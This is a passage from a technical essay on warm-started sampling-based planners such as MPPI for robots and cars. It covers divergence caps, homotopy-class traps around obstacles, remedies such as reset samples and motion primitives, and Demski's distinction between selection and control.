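A real batch limits each update in another way, because the planner can choose only among the samples it has drawn. Take random shooting with K samples, and rank all possible plans by cost from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If ties are negligible, a plan at rank r is K(1 − r)ᴷ⁻¹ times as likely to be the best of K as it is to be a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning plans gives

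KL(best of K ‖ proposal) = log K − (K − 1)/K.

With 1,000 samples and no ties, the divergence is 5.9 nats, and ties can only lower it. No plan becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base proposal. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) covers the same selection rule for language models, which is to draw n responses and keep the best. It gives an upper bound on the divergence that is about log n when every response is rare, and notes that this exceeds the true divergence by (n − 1)/n.

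The same cap applies to MPPI's exponential weights if the planner draws one sample with probability equal to its weight, because no weight exceeds one. For rewards that span one unit, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the divergence of the exact target from such a draw by sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 0.1, this bound is 5.5 nats for 1,000 samples and 0.055 nats for 100,000.

Because of the cap, reaching a distant target in one batch takes many samples. In the example, the target for the fixed reference is 12.6 nats from the base proposal, so a single weighted draw from the base needs at least e¹²·⁶, or about 300,000, samples to match it. The effective sample size implies an even larger batch, since about 20 million draws from the base are equivalent to one draw from the target. If the samples are centred on 5 and carry the correct weights, 87% of the batch is effective.

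Lei and colleagues' error bound shows the same effect. It grows with the square root of the number of draws needed per effective sample. That square root is about 4,500 for samples from the base and 1.07 for samples around 5. The carried plan can therefore make a fixed reference practical with fewer samples, without changing its answer. Starting from zero with 1,000 samples, the corrected planner would reach about 3 in its first round and get close to 5 within another round or two.

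### Re-centring removes the cap

Both limits, log K nats and a K-fold increase in density, are relative to the proposal that generated the batch. Once the planner centres a new Gaussian on the result, the same limits apply to the next batch, relative to the new Gaussian.

As soon as a Gaussian proposal moves, its density relative to the base no longer has an upper limit. Moving it by one standard deviation multiplies the density by exp(z − ½) at a point z standard deviations from the old centre, a factor of about 90 at z = 5 and 13,000 at z = 10. The divergence in nats remains finite, but it can grow with every round.

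Suppose the cost keeps falling as the plan moves further in one direction. A single draw from the base proposal has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ of landing more than ten standard deviations out in that direction, so a planner that samples only from the base needs about 10²³ draws to expect one success. The best of 1,000 draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations out on average. A planner that centres each batch of 1,000 on the best sample from the previous batch reaches about 9.7 standard deviations after three rounds and passes ten in the fourth, using 4,000 draws in all.

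Those 4,000 draws find the far point because the cost falls all the way there. They don't search the whole space as 10²³ draws would. If plans got worse before they got better, nothing would steer the early rounds in that direction.

In a long plan, a finite batch also adds random drift unrelated to cost. Consider a plan with two controls at each of 100 steps, or 200 numbers. A single random sample typically lies √200, or about 14, standard deviations from the centre, so centring the next Gaussian on it moves the plan about 100 nats. This doesn't conflict with the cap of log K, which applies to the chosen sample's distribution over many possible batches. Averaging divides the drift in nats by roughly the effective sample size, so with an effective sample size of 10, each update still moves the plan about 10 nats at random.

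With a moving reference, these random moves accumulate in any direction that doesn't affect the cost. If an action goes through 100 updates with an effective sample size of 10, it drifts by about √(100/10), or 3.2, standard deviations before the machine executes it. With a fixed reference, the corrected weights pull the action back toward zero in those directions at every update.

### Limits from the tail and the motors

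The shift also limits drift because it removes the oldest action at each time step. With zero filling and one update per time step, a new action starts at zero and is updated at most H times before it is removed. If each update moves it by at most δ standard deviations, it stays within Hδ standard deviations of zero.

Repeating the last action weakens this limit, because the new action starts from the value the old last action had drifted to and continues from there. A three-step version of the example, in which each action separately has the cost (u − 10)², shows the difference.

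| Planner | Plan once it settles | Nats from base |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, either tail | 5, 5, 5 | 37.5 |
| Moving reference, zero tail | 8.75, 7.5, 5 | 78.9 |
| Moving reference, repeated tail | 10, 10, 10 | 150 |

With zero filling, the machine executes 8.75 at every step, however long it runs. This limit matters only when the horizon is short or the updates are weak. With a horizon of 100 and updates that close half the gap, the executed action would be almost exactly 10. If each update closed only a tenth of the gap, a ten-step horizon would limit the action to about 6.5.

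Physical limits on the controls are often the firmest bound on how far the plan can move. If the steering can turn 20 degrees either way and the samples have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, no allowed angle is more than five standard deviations from straight ahead. This caps the drift at 12.5 nats per angle, or 1,250 nats for a plan of 100 angles. The cap applies to the plan if the planner clips its samples before averaging them, as Honda suggests. Williams and colleagues instead apply the limit inside the model. Their plan could then contain an angle of 30 degrees, but the simulated car would turn its wheels only 20 degrees, and the predicted states would be the same as for a planned angle of 20.

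### Proximal updates

Some recent planners explicitly limit how much the proposal can change, which might seem to settle the question of drift. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, minimize the average cost subject to

KL(new proposal ‖ previous proposal) ≤ ε.

The planner computes the temperature that meets this limit, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one. In a test with 100 samples and five rounds per time step, ε = 2 gave the lowest cost for swinging up a pole on a cart. Larger values allowed overly aggressive updates, and smaller ones needed more rounds.

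The limit applies only between consecutive proposals. If the spread stays fixed, a limit of 2 nats allows the mean to move two standard deviations per round. In the single-action example, the mean could therefore be 10 standard deviations, or 50 nats, from the base after five rounds without breaking the limit. The actual method also updates the spread, which changes the size of later steps. Walker and colleagues start the next time step from the shifted mean and repeat its last action, so the distance already covered carries over.

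Wang and colleagues adapt two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and SPO, for planners that take many optimization steps on one batch of rollouts. For each sampled plan, both methods track the ratio of its density under the new proposal to its density under the proposal that generated it. PPO-MPPI removes any benefit from pushing this ratio past a threshold in the favourable direction. SPO-MPPI adds a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from one.

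Even within one time step, PPO-MPPI sets no firm limit on how far the plan can move. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient of a ratio vanishes once the ratio passes the threshold, which can allow a large shift. SPO-MPPI discourages such shifts more directly, and its ratios generally varied less in their experiments. Neither method can keep every ratio below a fixed cap while moving the centre of a Gaussian, because the ratio is unbounded in the tail.

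The reference moves across time steps because the algorithm shifts the optimized proposal and then measures the next ratios against it. Wang and colleagues' guarantees concern improvement in the smoothed cost. They prove that, with unlimited samples, PPO-MPPI approaches a point where the slope of that cost is zero. In the example with a fixed cost, the only such point is 10, so the convergence theorem implies that the plan will move the full 50 nats from the base.

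These proximal updates limit how far one noisy batch can move the plan, but they don't bound its total drift from the base proposal. To limit total drift as well, an engineer could add a second constraint, KL(new proposal ‖ base proposal) ≤ B, or use a fixed penalty like the one in ProxPI.

### Drift of the plan and drift of behavior

A limit on the plan at each step doesn't limit what the machine does over a whole run. Williams and colleagues assume that the motors carry out each command u with Gaussian error, so the executed action has distribution N(u, Σ) and the machine's behavior can be compared with that of the base proposal. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence over a run is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given everything that happened before it.

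In the single-action example, a controller with the fixed reference executes the action 5 at every step, with noise of variance 1. Each step adds 12.5 nats of divergence from the base proposal, for a total of 1,250 over 100 steps. With the moving reference, the divergence per step approaches 50 nats, and the total reaches about 4,900 over the same run. The fixed reference limits how much each step adds, but the total still grows for as long as the machine runs.

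Divergence from the base also accumulates when the planner starts fresh at every step, because it selects again each time from the state its earlier selections produced. A planner that draws 1,000 plans from the base at each step and executes the first action of the best one may add as much as 5.9 nats per step. After 100 steps the total could reach 590 nats, and the sequence of actions could be up to 10³⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base.

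A robot allowed to move this far from the base proposal may still do nothing useful with that freedom. Im and colleagues' quadruped and humanoid had many chances to depart from their walking policies, but when each plan started fresh, they stayed close to the trained motions and never began to rear or squat. Rearing takes a coordinated series of unusual actions, and the controller discarded each partial correction before building on it.

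The number of nats is also a poor guide to how different the behavior looks. A plan can change a lot in its later actions, which the car may never execute in that form, or beyond the steering limit, where the wheels no longer respond. But near an obstacle, a change of a degree or two may determine whether the car passes on the left or right.

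## When the carried plan traps the planner

A car approaching a parked van can pass it on either side. At first the left looks slightly better, so the planner settles on a plan that steers left. Then an oncoming vehicle starts to close the left-hand gap, and the right becomes the better side. A planner that searched widely from scratch might find the right-hand route straight away, but a warm-started planner draws nearly all its samples around the left-hand plan, so almost none pass the van on the right. Samples that steer only part of the way across hit the van and get almost no weight. The planner therefore keeps refining the left-hand plan while the gap closes.

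### Classes of path

Two paths with the same start and end belong to the same homotopy class if one can deform gradually into the other without touching an obstacle. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) uses this definition to sort a robot's possible routes. A narrow and a wide swerve to the left of the van are in the same class, but a left-hand path and a right-hand path aren't, because gradually deforming one into the other would take the path through the van.

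When obstacles move, the paths run through time as well as space, so crossing in front of a cyclist and crossing behind one belong to different classes, even if the car follows the same line on the road. M obstacles on flat ground can give 2ᴹ classes, not counting paths that loop around an obstacle, so ten pedestrians could give 1,024.

A receding-horizon plan fits the definition only loosely, because its end isn't fixed. *Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic* (Bouzidi, Yao and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the requirement of a shared end point for this reason. A plan that stops short of the van doesn't yet pass it on either side, and a few more updates can still move the plan's end from one side to the other.

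Local refinement rarely repairs a plan that is in the wrong class. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026) reports a test in which MPPI planned routes for groups of robots, starting from straight lines. It succeeded in 96–98% of cases on a basic map, but in at most 17% on a map with rooms and 25% on a map with shelves. Another local planner also struggled on those two maps until it was given obstacle-aware starting routes, which raised its success to 99–100%. The test concerns the starting route, though, and doesn't isolate the effect of carrying a plan from step to step.

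### Sample spread and barrier width

We can estimate the chance of switching by reducing the plan to one number, the sideways distance at which the car passes the centre of the van. If the van and a safety margin block a strip 2 m wide, and the carried plan passes 0.2 m outside its left edge, a sample must land at least 2.2 m to the right of the carried plan to clear the van on the other side. If the samples have a standard deviation of σ metres at the van, the probability of this is Φ(−2.2/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the expected number of such samples in a batch of 1,200.

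| Width of blocked strip | σ = 0.5 m | σ = 1 m | σ = 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 | 138 | 329 |
| 2 m | 0.006 | 17 | 163 |
| 4 m | practically 0 | 0.016 | 21 |

At σ = 1 m, doubling the strip's width from 2 m to 4 m makes a right-hand sample about a thousand times rarer, while doubling the batch size would only double the expected number of right-hand samples. At 0.006 right-hand samples per batch, a planner that runs 40 times a second draws one about every four seconds on average. A car at 10 m/s travels about 40 m in that time.

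The trap also gets harder to escape as the car approaches the van. If each sample adds a constant sideways acceleration, its sideways displacement grows with the square of the time available. The samples' spread at the van therefore shrinks from 2 m when the van is two seconds away to 0.5 m when it is one second away, and the expected count falls from 163 to 0.006. Some of this effect is physical, since a late swerve is harder to make.

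Finding a right-hand sample isn't enough to switch sides either, because MPPI averages it with the others. Suppose that all plans on one side have the same cost and that collisions get no weight. At σ = 1 m, about 58% of the samples clear the van on the left and 1.4% on the right. The right-hand samples get half the total weight only if their cost is lower by λ log(0.58/0.014), or about 3.7λ. At σ = 0.5 m, the required difference is 11.7λ, even with unlimited samples. A warm start thus biases the planner toward the current side by an amount that depends on the noise and the width of the van, not on the cost of changing course.

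Even when the right-hand samples have half the weight, the averaged plan passes 0.26 m to the left of the van's centre and would hit the van. If there is time for another update, the next batch starts from that plan and completes the switch. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) describes this averaging problem in a simulated car. With a single Gaussian, the planner averaged the left and right routes and kept heading for the obstacle, while a mixture of two Gaussians represented both routes.

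In *Projection-Retraction MPPI* (2026), a robot arm carried a tray past an obstacle, and the tray was wide for the available clearance. When the obstacle lay near the middle of the intended path, a large fraction of the samples collided and too few passed on either side. On the 18 obstacle placements where a planner with only a collision penalty succeeded, its path averaged 1.34 m. A planner that first projected its samples into the collision-free region averaged 0.62 m.

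### When a disturbance spoils the whole plan

A carried plan can also fail all at once. If a car hits a rut and spins, the steering it planned while facing forwards may now take it off the track, and every sample is a small variation on that steering. Williams and colleagues warn that an exceptionally strong disturbance can push all the sampled trajectories into a region where the car may be unable to recover. MPPI's weights always add up to one, so the planner still produces a normal-looking average even when every sample is terrible.

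Trevisan and Alonso-Mora (2024) produced a similar failure with a real wheeled robot in *Biased-MPPI*. They threw a box in front of the robot as it drove toward a goal at about 2 m/s. The cost function added a fixed penalty for each predicted time step too close to the box, and every sample around the carried plan hit the box. MPPI therefore gave the most weight to the samples that spent the least time in collision. The robot hit the box six times in about ten runs.

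### Reset samples and full restarts

To free a trapped planner, Williams and colleagues draw less than 1% of each batch, at most a dozen of 1,200 samples, around zero control instead of the carried plan. After a bad disturbance, one of these samples may have a far lower trajectory cost than all the others and take nearly all the weight, which resets the plan in a single update. With the proper importance weights, these samples don't bias the estimate.

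In the van example, 12 reset samples, centred on zero with σ = 0.5 m, have a 24% chance per batch of including one that clears the van on the right, compared with 0.6% for the 1,200 samples around the carried plan. The 24% overstates the benefit because the example treats the plan as a single number. Over a hundred time steps, independent noise around zero mostly cancels, and the car goes roughly straight on. Reset samples work best when doing nothing is a reasonable emergency action, as it is for a car that can coast but not for a quadrotor.

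Adding a single well-chosen sample can help more. When Trevisan and Alonso-Mora added one braking manoeuvre to the batch of 300 samples, the robot stopped in time and never hit the box. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) likewise includes a zero-velocity sample in every batch so the planner can converge on braking when all other samples fail.

Restarting from scratch at every step, as PlaNet does, removes the carried plan's influence, but a planner with time for only one brief update may still fail to choose a side. In the van example, if the planner starts from the middle with σ = 0.5 m, equal numbers of samples clear the van on each side. The right-hand route's cost must be about 2.5λ lower than the left's before the averaged plan clears the van. If the two routes have nearly equal costs, random differences between batches of samples can also push successive plans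 toward opposite sides.

### Suggestions from other controllers

Biased-MPPI extends the braking idea to several simple controllers, such as "brake", "go slowly" or "head for the goal". At each step, the planner takes one sample from each controller and draws the rest around the carried plan as usual. It then weights all the samples by cost alone.

That last choice introduces the bias in the method's name. A fixed suggestion has no spread and so no ordinary probability density, which makes it awkward to apply the usual correction for where samples come from. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora drop the correction, so the reference is the distribution that produced the samples, as in other versions of MPPI that weight by cost alone. Here that distribution includes the suggestions, so each one pulls the result toward itself. If several suggestions are slow manoeuvres, the planner drives more slowly than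 it would under the cost function alone.

In a test of this, two simulated boats had to cross each other's paths. Both started at rest, and each assumed the other would keep its current velocity, so both planned to cross first. Once it was clear that both were moving, the boat without right of way should have yielded, but all its samples still crossed first. Ordinary MPPI had between 4 and 10 collisions in every set of 50 runs, and adding samples brought no steady improvement. Biased-MPPI had no collisions or right-of-way violations at any sample size.

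The bias became visible in runs with four boats in a narrow Amsterdam canal. Using 50 samples, ordinary MPPI had 16 collisions in 50 runs. Biased-MPPI, whose five suggestions made up a tenth of the samples, had no collisions, but its boats deadlocked in 10 runs, possibly because of the braking suggestion. With more samples, the deadlocks almost disappeared and the gap between the planners narrowed, to 49 successes against 47 at the largest sample size.

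### Motion primitives

Mathisen, Vaaler and colleagues (2026), in *MP-MPPI*, add ready-made manoeuvres, called motion primitives, instead of running other controllers. They start from the observation that the size of the noise limits how much a plan can change in one update. More noise would raise that limit, but they warn that it often destabilizes the machine. (Too little noise can do so too, as the pendulum experiments showed.)

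Their planner for a simulated quadcopter drew 1,024 noisy samples per update and added 27 primitives, each computed in advance to move the quadcopter toward a different point in a 3 × 3 × 3 grid. The quadcopter had five seconds to fly through 300 randomly placed pillars. Over 100 runs, the primitives increased the average distance from 48.0 m to 66.6 m and reduced the standard deviation from 18.0 m to 12.6 m. These differences are far larger than chance would explain. Collisions fell from one to zero, which could easily be luck. In another test, a wall suddenly appeared in the quadcopter's model 5 m ahead as it flew. Ordinary MPPI crashed, while a primitive led the other planner to a turn that avoided the wall.

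The primitives add less than 3% to the number of rollouts. Mathisen and colleagues caution that the engineer has to tune the balance between primitives and noise, because too many primitives pull the average toward manoeuvres that don't quite suit the situation. They also leave open whether primitives cause less bias than the suggestions in Biased-MPPI.

### One plan for each class

Adding a few rough alternatives to the batch gives the carried plan an unfair advantage, because it may already have had a hundred updates, while a new candidate has had none. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that the better of two unrefined trajectories needn't lead to the better optimum. In their system, a neural network that predicts traffic also proposes several trajectories for the car. The planner improves each by sampling around it, then compares the best one with the carried plan, using the latest predictions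 for both. In 100 simulated highway merges, this raised the success rate from 73% to 88% and reduced the collision rate from 16% to 8%.

A planner can go further and keep a separate plan for every class, but the number of classes grows quickly. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) starts with a planner that solves one problem for each of the 16 combinations of sides for the four most urgent obstacles. That planner uses derivatives instead of sampling, and constraints hold each solution to its assigned sides. The paper's own planner, SideNet-MPC, solves at most two problems. A neural network proposes one combination of sides, and the planner compares it with the combination it used at the previous step.

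In 100 simulated runs through mixed traffic, the full planner succeeded 97 times and SideNet-MPC 90 times. The full planner took 35.5 milliseconds per step on 16 processor threads, while SideNet-MPC took 18.6 milliseconds on one thread. Both fit within the 200-millisecond control period, so the reduced computation matters mainly for small onboard computers.

With only two candidates, the planner can get stuck if both are wrong. The previous combination was once a proposal too, so a network that keeps proposing a blocked side eventually supplies both candidates. Lee and colleagues saw this with simpler networks that ignored the gaps between obstacles. The vehicle stopped in front of a gap too narrow for it and stayed there until the run timed out at 150 seconds.

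Sampling planners can keep several centres, but they must then divide their samples among them. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) tested a cross-entropy planner on U-shaped obstacles that trapped its single-centre version. Performance improved up to three centres and declined with four, probably because each had too few samples. The centres also need to be kept apart. In *Beyond Pure Sampling*, Aoyama, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared MPPI with one centre and with eight, using the same total number of samples. With the shorter horizon, eight centres raised a quadrotor's success rate from 44% to 63% but lowered a simulated car's from 50% to 46%. They explain that, without explicit separation, centres can end up in the same class, which leaves a single search with fewer samples. A version that pushed the centres apart reached 75%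 for the quadrotor and 78% for the car.

### The case for staying with a choice

*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization* warns that following the lowest-cost trajectory at every step can still cause collisions if the class changes frequently. A car that steers left for a tenth of a second and then right for a tenth of a second drives into the van, even if each decision was the best one at the time. The paper's remedy is to multiply the cost of the previously chosen class by a constant between 0 and 1 before comparing classes. A constant of 1 gives that class no advantage, while 0 makes the planner keep it for as long as it has a feasible plan.

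SideNet-MPC has a similar rule. It keeps the previous combination unless its cost exceeds the new one's by more than 20% of their average, which means that the old combination has to be about 22% more expensive before the planner drops it. (For very small costs, a fixed tolerance applies instead.)

Venkatesh, Bianchini and colleagues (2025) added a preference of this kind in *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity*. Their robot arm pushes objects into position with a ball-shaped tip. At every step, the controller either continues pushing or moves the tip to a better starting point. When it always took the option with the lowest predicted cost, it showed "indecisive behavior", which they attribute mainly to variation in the solver's results. They therefore made the controller keep its current mode unless an alternative was clearly better.

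This could trap the arm, so if the object makes no progress for a set time, the controller has to stop pushing and move to the best starting point it has found. The real arm reached all 67 target positions for a jack-shaped object before safety limits ended the runs. In simulation, a version that chose its new starting point at random failed to reach 18 of 50 targets. This result supports using predicted costs to choose where to go next, but it doesn't measure the benefit of the preference itself.

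Aoyama and colleagues reached a related conclusion with a hybrid planner that alternates between derivative-based improvement and random sampling. They found that "overly frequent sampling is counterproductive", because random changes often break constraints and the optimizer needs several uninterrupted steps to repair the plan. They now sample only at the start of each planning cycle. This applies to sampling that disrupts a partly optimized plan, so it isn't an argument against MPPI drawing a new batch at every update.

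There is also a theory of when to commit. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* considers a particle moving toward a wall with two narrow openings, at +1 and −1. Random noise of strength ν pushes the particle sideways, and T is the time left before it reaches the wall. The best sideways control at position x is

u = (1/T) [tanh(x/(νT)) − x].

While νT is greater than 1, the particle should steer toward the middle, because noise may still carry it to either opening. Once νT falls below 1, it should aim for one opening. With ν = 1 and the particle at 0.5, the best control is −0.13 when T = 2 and +0.52 when T = 0.5. Without noise, the particle should aim for one opening from the start. A planner may therefore be behaving correctly when it hasn't picked an opening yet, or when it doesn't switch openings at the last moment.

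### Telling commitment from trapping

A car that keeps left after going right has a lower predicted cost could be trapped, or it could be avoiding a high-cost change of direction. Success rates for whole controllers don't show which is happening. Comparing the predicted costs of the two plans doesn't either, because a car that always follows the lower-cost plan can crash.

A more direct test would be to copy the simulation at the moment of disagreement. One copy continues with the carried plan, and the second gets the best plan from the opposite class, refined as thoroughly as the carried one. Both run the same planner with the same disturbances. If the second copy repeatedly has a lower total cost, the carried plan was a trap, but if it does worse, keeping the carried plan was justified.

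An engineer could also measure the preference by changing the scene slowly in both directions. Lee and colleagues did half of this when they slid one obstacle away from another. The full planner changed sides when the gap reached between 3.22 m and 3.54 m, close to the 3.4 m that the vehicle and its margin needed. They solved each gap separately, so no previous choice affected the result. If a warm-started planner changed sides at 4 m as the gap widened and at 3 m as it narrowed, the difference would measure the effect of the carried plan. Repeating the test with more exploration noise would help identify the cause. Noise doesn't change the real penalty for changing sides, which depends on the vehicle and the road, so if the difference shrinks a lot, most of the apparent preference comes from the sampling.

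## Whether a warm-started planner selects or controls

A warm-started planner is hard to classify under Demski's distinction between selection and control. Demski separated the two because people were calling both "optimization" and, in Demski's view, making mistakes as a result. A car with such a planner may keep to the left of a van only because its last plan did. The planner seems to have chosen something, since it simulated 1,200 candidates before turning the wheel, but it hardly sampled the right-hand routes, so it would be odd to say that it chose the left-hand route from all those available.

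### The prototypes and the criteria

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski's prototype of selection is simulated annealing, which tries one candidate after another, sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck, and outputs a single answer. The prototype of control is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as it flies. It flies only once, so evaluating any other course requires imagining a flight that never happened.

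Simulated annealing evaluates every candidate it tries, and trying one doesn't change how good the others are. It can run offline for as long as necessary, because only its final output matters. A missile has to steer as it flies, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

Demski finds counterexamples to most of these criteria. A thermostat that reads the temperature perfectly is still a controller, and a chess program is still searching even though it can only estimate how good a move is. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown but fixed odds. Playing one machine doesn't affect the others, but Demski calls this control because the gambler can't undo a loss. The contrast between offline and online processes comes closest to a definition, but evolution looks more like an online process, and Demski considers it an obvious case of selection.

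Evolution does badly on the other criteria too. A commenter on the essay found that it clearly passes only one of four, because each organism gets direct feedback. Evolution reaches new genomes only through small changes to old ones, earlier organisms make up much of the environment in which later ones compete, and the current output matters throughout. So a process can fail most of the checklist and still be what Demski means by selection. A planner's score on the checklist is therefore not enough by itself to settle whether it selects or controls.

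Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, and it searches through many possible moves at each turn. Demski regards putting search inside a controller as the best way known to make it powerful. A search can also contain a controller, because a good search algorithm has to decide which candidate to try next and can't recover the computation it has spent.

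Demski ends by questioning the distinction between selection and control. Selection describes what happens inside a process, while control describes how well the process performs when seen from outside, and the same process can often be analyzed both ways. The distinction may therefore be better for classifying analyses than objects.

### Three planners in the same state

The criteria give different answers for three planners that use the same model and cost function. The first starts fresh at every step. The other two are warm-started: one keeps a fixed reference and corrects its weights, while the other moves its reference and bases its weights on cost alone.

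Within one time step, all three planners appear to select. They draw candidates from a Gaussian, so every action sequence has some chance of being drawn, and they simulate each candidate's cost independently of the rest of the batch. MPPI selects less literally than iCEM because it averages its candidates. Viewed from outside the planner, all three are controllers, since the car takes one path and each action changes the state from which the next search begins.

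The planners differ in what one search leaves behind for the next. The table assumes unlimited samples, except in its first row.

| | Fresh start | Warm start, fixed reference | Warm start, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do a real batch's candidates lie? | Near the base proposal | Near the carried plan | Near the carried plan |
| Does each candidate get feedback? | Yes, a simulated cost | Yes, a simulated cost | Yes, a simulated cost |
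| In the same state, can an earlier plan change the result? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a second update in the same state change the plan? | No | No | Yes, unless the plan has settled |
| Which part of the output matters later? | The executed action | The executed action | The whole plan |

The earlier single-action example, with cost (u − 10)² and a temperature of 2, gives numerical values for the third row. Suppose each planner faces this cost twice, once with a carried plan of 0 and once with a carried plan of 8. The fresh-start and fixed-reference planners return 5 both times, while the moving-reference planner returns 5 when the carried plan is 0 and 9 when it is 8.

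With a fixed reference and unlimited samples, the carried plan only saves computation. With a finite batch, the result also depends on the carried plan, but this is sampling error, so a larger batch reduces it. The moving-reference planner would still return 5 and 9 with a billion samples. An engineer could therefore test whether a planner's dependence on the carried plan is only sampling error by holding the state fixed, changing the carried plan and increasing the batch size.

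The moving reference also makes the objective depend partly on how candidates are picked, whereas Demski's prototype of selection keeps the two separate. Ito and colleagues point out that the sampling distribution in this version of MPPI is also a factor in the target distribution. Sampling more widely therefore changes which plan the update targets, as well as how thoroughly the planner searches for it.

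### The case for selection inside control

We can describe the planner in Demski's terms as a controller with a search inside it. It compares plans only in its model, where a crash damages nothing, so it can simulate a thousand crashes and lose only time, whereas the gambler at the slot machines pays for every trial.

Wagener and colleagues make the same division in their online-learning account. They treat the executed action as "side information", separate from the carried plan, because the learner can't undo it. On this description, control covers the one action executed at each time step, and selection covers the other H − 1, which can still be revised.

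Demski also considers local search and doesn't think it blurs the distinction between selection and control. A local search looks only at small changes to its latest candidate, but it could still try the others. Demski compares this to using a controller within a search to make it more efficient, and mentions estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a model of where good candidates lie. CEM is one of these algorithms. A warm-started planner would then have three layers: a process that steers the car, a search within it for a plan, and a rule within the search for choosing where to sample next.

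A further argument is that lowering the temperature can make a moving-reference planner's memory as weak as one likes. Given unlimited samples and a single well-defined best plan for each state, the pull toward the carried plan that Yoon and Kim identified disappears as the temperature approaches zero, for nonlinear machines too. Fiedler and Borghi show that a single exact update can land close to the best plan from far away, which they see as a partial justification for making only one update per time step. In the example, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.02 changes the two answers from 5 and 9 to 9.90 and 9.98. If lowering one parameter can remove a planner's memory, it seems strange to say that the memory makes it a different kind of process.

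### The case for one search along one path

That last argument depends heavily on having unlimited samples. At a temperature of 0.02, a planner that starts from 0 needs samples near 9.9, almost ten standard deviations away, and would have to draw about 10²² samples to expect even one that far out. With 1,000 samples, it gives nearly all the weight to the best one, which lies at about 3.2 on average, and the next batch starts from there. Lowering the temperature of a real planner therefore doesn't make it complete the whole search in one step. Where the plan ends up still depends on where it started, but now because there are too few samples.

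At ordinary temperatures, each update is small by design. Fazlyab and colleagues showed that an exact MPPI update is one step of gradient descent, so a single update is hardly a search. On the dirt-track car, the search for an action takes up to a hundred updates spread over 2.5 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car covers 25 m in that time while steering by the unfinished result.

Each of those steering actions also changes the cost function for the next update, because the next batch of samples starts from the resulting state. Simulated annealing can try a poor candidate without changing the value of the others, but after a car acts on a poor intermediate plan, its planner has to search from wherever that plan took the car.

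This weakens Demski's point that a local search leaves the other candidates available. An offline search that goes wrong can restart elsewhere and lose only computation, but a car may reach the van before its planner has sampled a single right-hand path. The right-hand route was available in the sense that the Gaussian gave it some probability, but it didn't stay available long enough to be sampled.

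The van limits any planner's options, with or without a carried plan, so the carried plan does not cause every missed turning. But if a thorough fresh search from the same state would still have found the right-hand route, the carried plan caused that part of the restriction.

A more basic problem with the three-layer description is that its layers don't stay separate. A chess program can throw away its search tree after making a move. In a warm-started planner, the carried plan determines where the search samples and is also the controller's memory. An engineer who changes the exploration covariance to improve the search therefore also changes the control law.

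### Zero and very large exploration

Neither description fits well in the two limits that Ito and colleagues studied. As exploration goes to zero, all the candidates become nearly identical and the planner replays its old plan. The program still draws 1,200 candidates, simulates them and weights them by cost, but it is selecting only in form because the costs no longer affect the result. It isn't controlling either, because the actions don't depend on the measured state. "Selection inside control" therefore describes the code accurately but describes the machine's behavior poorly. The other description also fits poorly, because a search that never moves isn't following a path.

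At the opposite limit, where exploration is very large and samples are unlimited, the carried plan no longer affects the result, and the planner does a complete search at every step. The claim that the search continues across time steps is then false, even though the planner still shifts its plan and centres the next batch on it.

For a linear machine with quadratic costs, this complete search gives the exact regulator, u = −0.794x in the two-step example. The machine would therefore behave the same whether a device simulated an unlimited number of futures at every step or simply multiplied the measured state by −0.794, which makes the device little more than a thermostat. This supports Demski's suspicion that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, because the same control law can be implemented with or without a search.

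Between the limits, which description fits better depends on how much of the gap to the best plan one update closes. In a direction where an update closes 90% of the gap, most of the search happens within that step, and "selection inside control" describes it well. In a direction where an update closes 9%, most of the plan comes from earlier steps.

A single plan usually has directions of both kinds, so the distinction applies more accurately to directions in the plan than to the planner as a whole.

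### Maps, internal search and optimizing systems

Demski also connects the distinction to the difference between map and territory. A chess program or a planner searches its model of the world, but its success depends on the actual consequences of its actions. Some later discussions focus on whether the candidates being searched are in the map or the territory. To find the heaviest stone in a pile, someone could weigh every stone and search the list of weights, which is search in a map, or compare the stones directly on a balance, which is search in the territory.

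This test classifies all three planners as searching in a map, because none of them tries several actions on the real machine to see which works best. The answer is clear, but it doesn't distinguish a planner with a memory from one without. The test also fits a single batch better than a long series, because each batch starts from a newly measured state that the car reached by carrying out the previous batch's result. Over a hundred updates, the search alternates between simulated and real driving.

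In a review posted under Demski's essay, Adam Shimi preferred to separate internal optimization (searching inside the system) from external optimization (behaving in a way that reliably brings about some outcome). Shimi suggested that the first implies the second. Another commenter objected that a search based on a wrong model of the world may optimize nothing outside itself, and Shimi replied that the implication probably holds if the search converges.

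The unstable planner in the two-step example is a stronger counterexample, because its model is perfect and its samples are unlimited. At a variance of 0.01, it lowers the smoothed predicted cost at every update, yet the machine moves 13.5% further from its target at each step. Shimi's convergence condition is the one that fails, because the planner makes only one small improvement before the machine moves, and the best plan changes faster than the updates can follow. The converse also fails, because the regulator u = −0.794x steers the machine reliably without any search.

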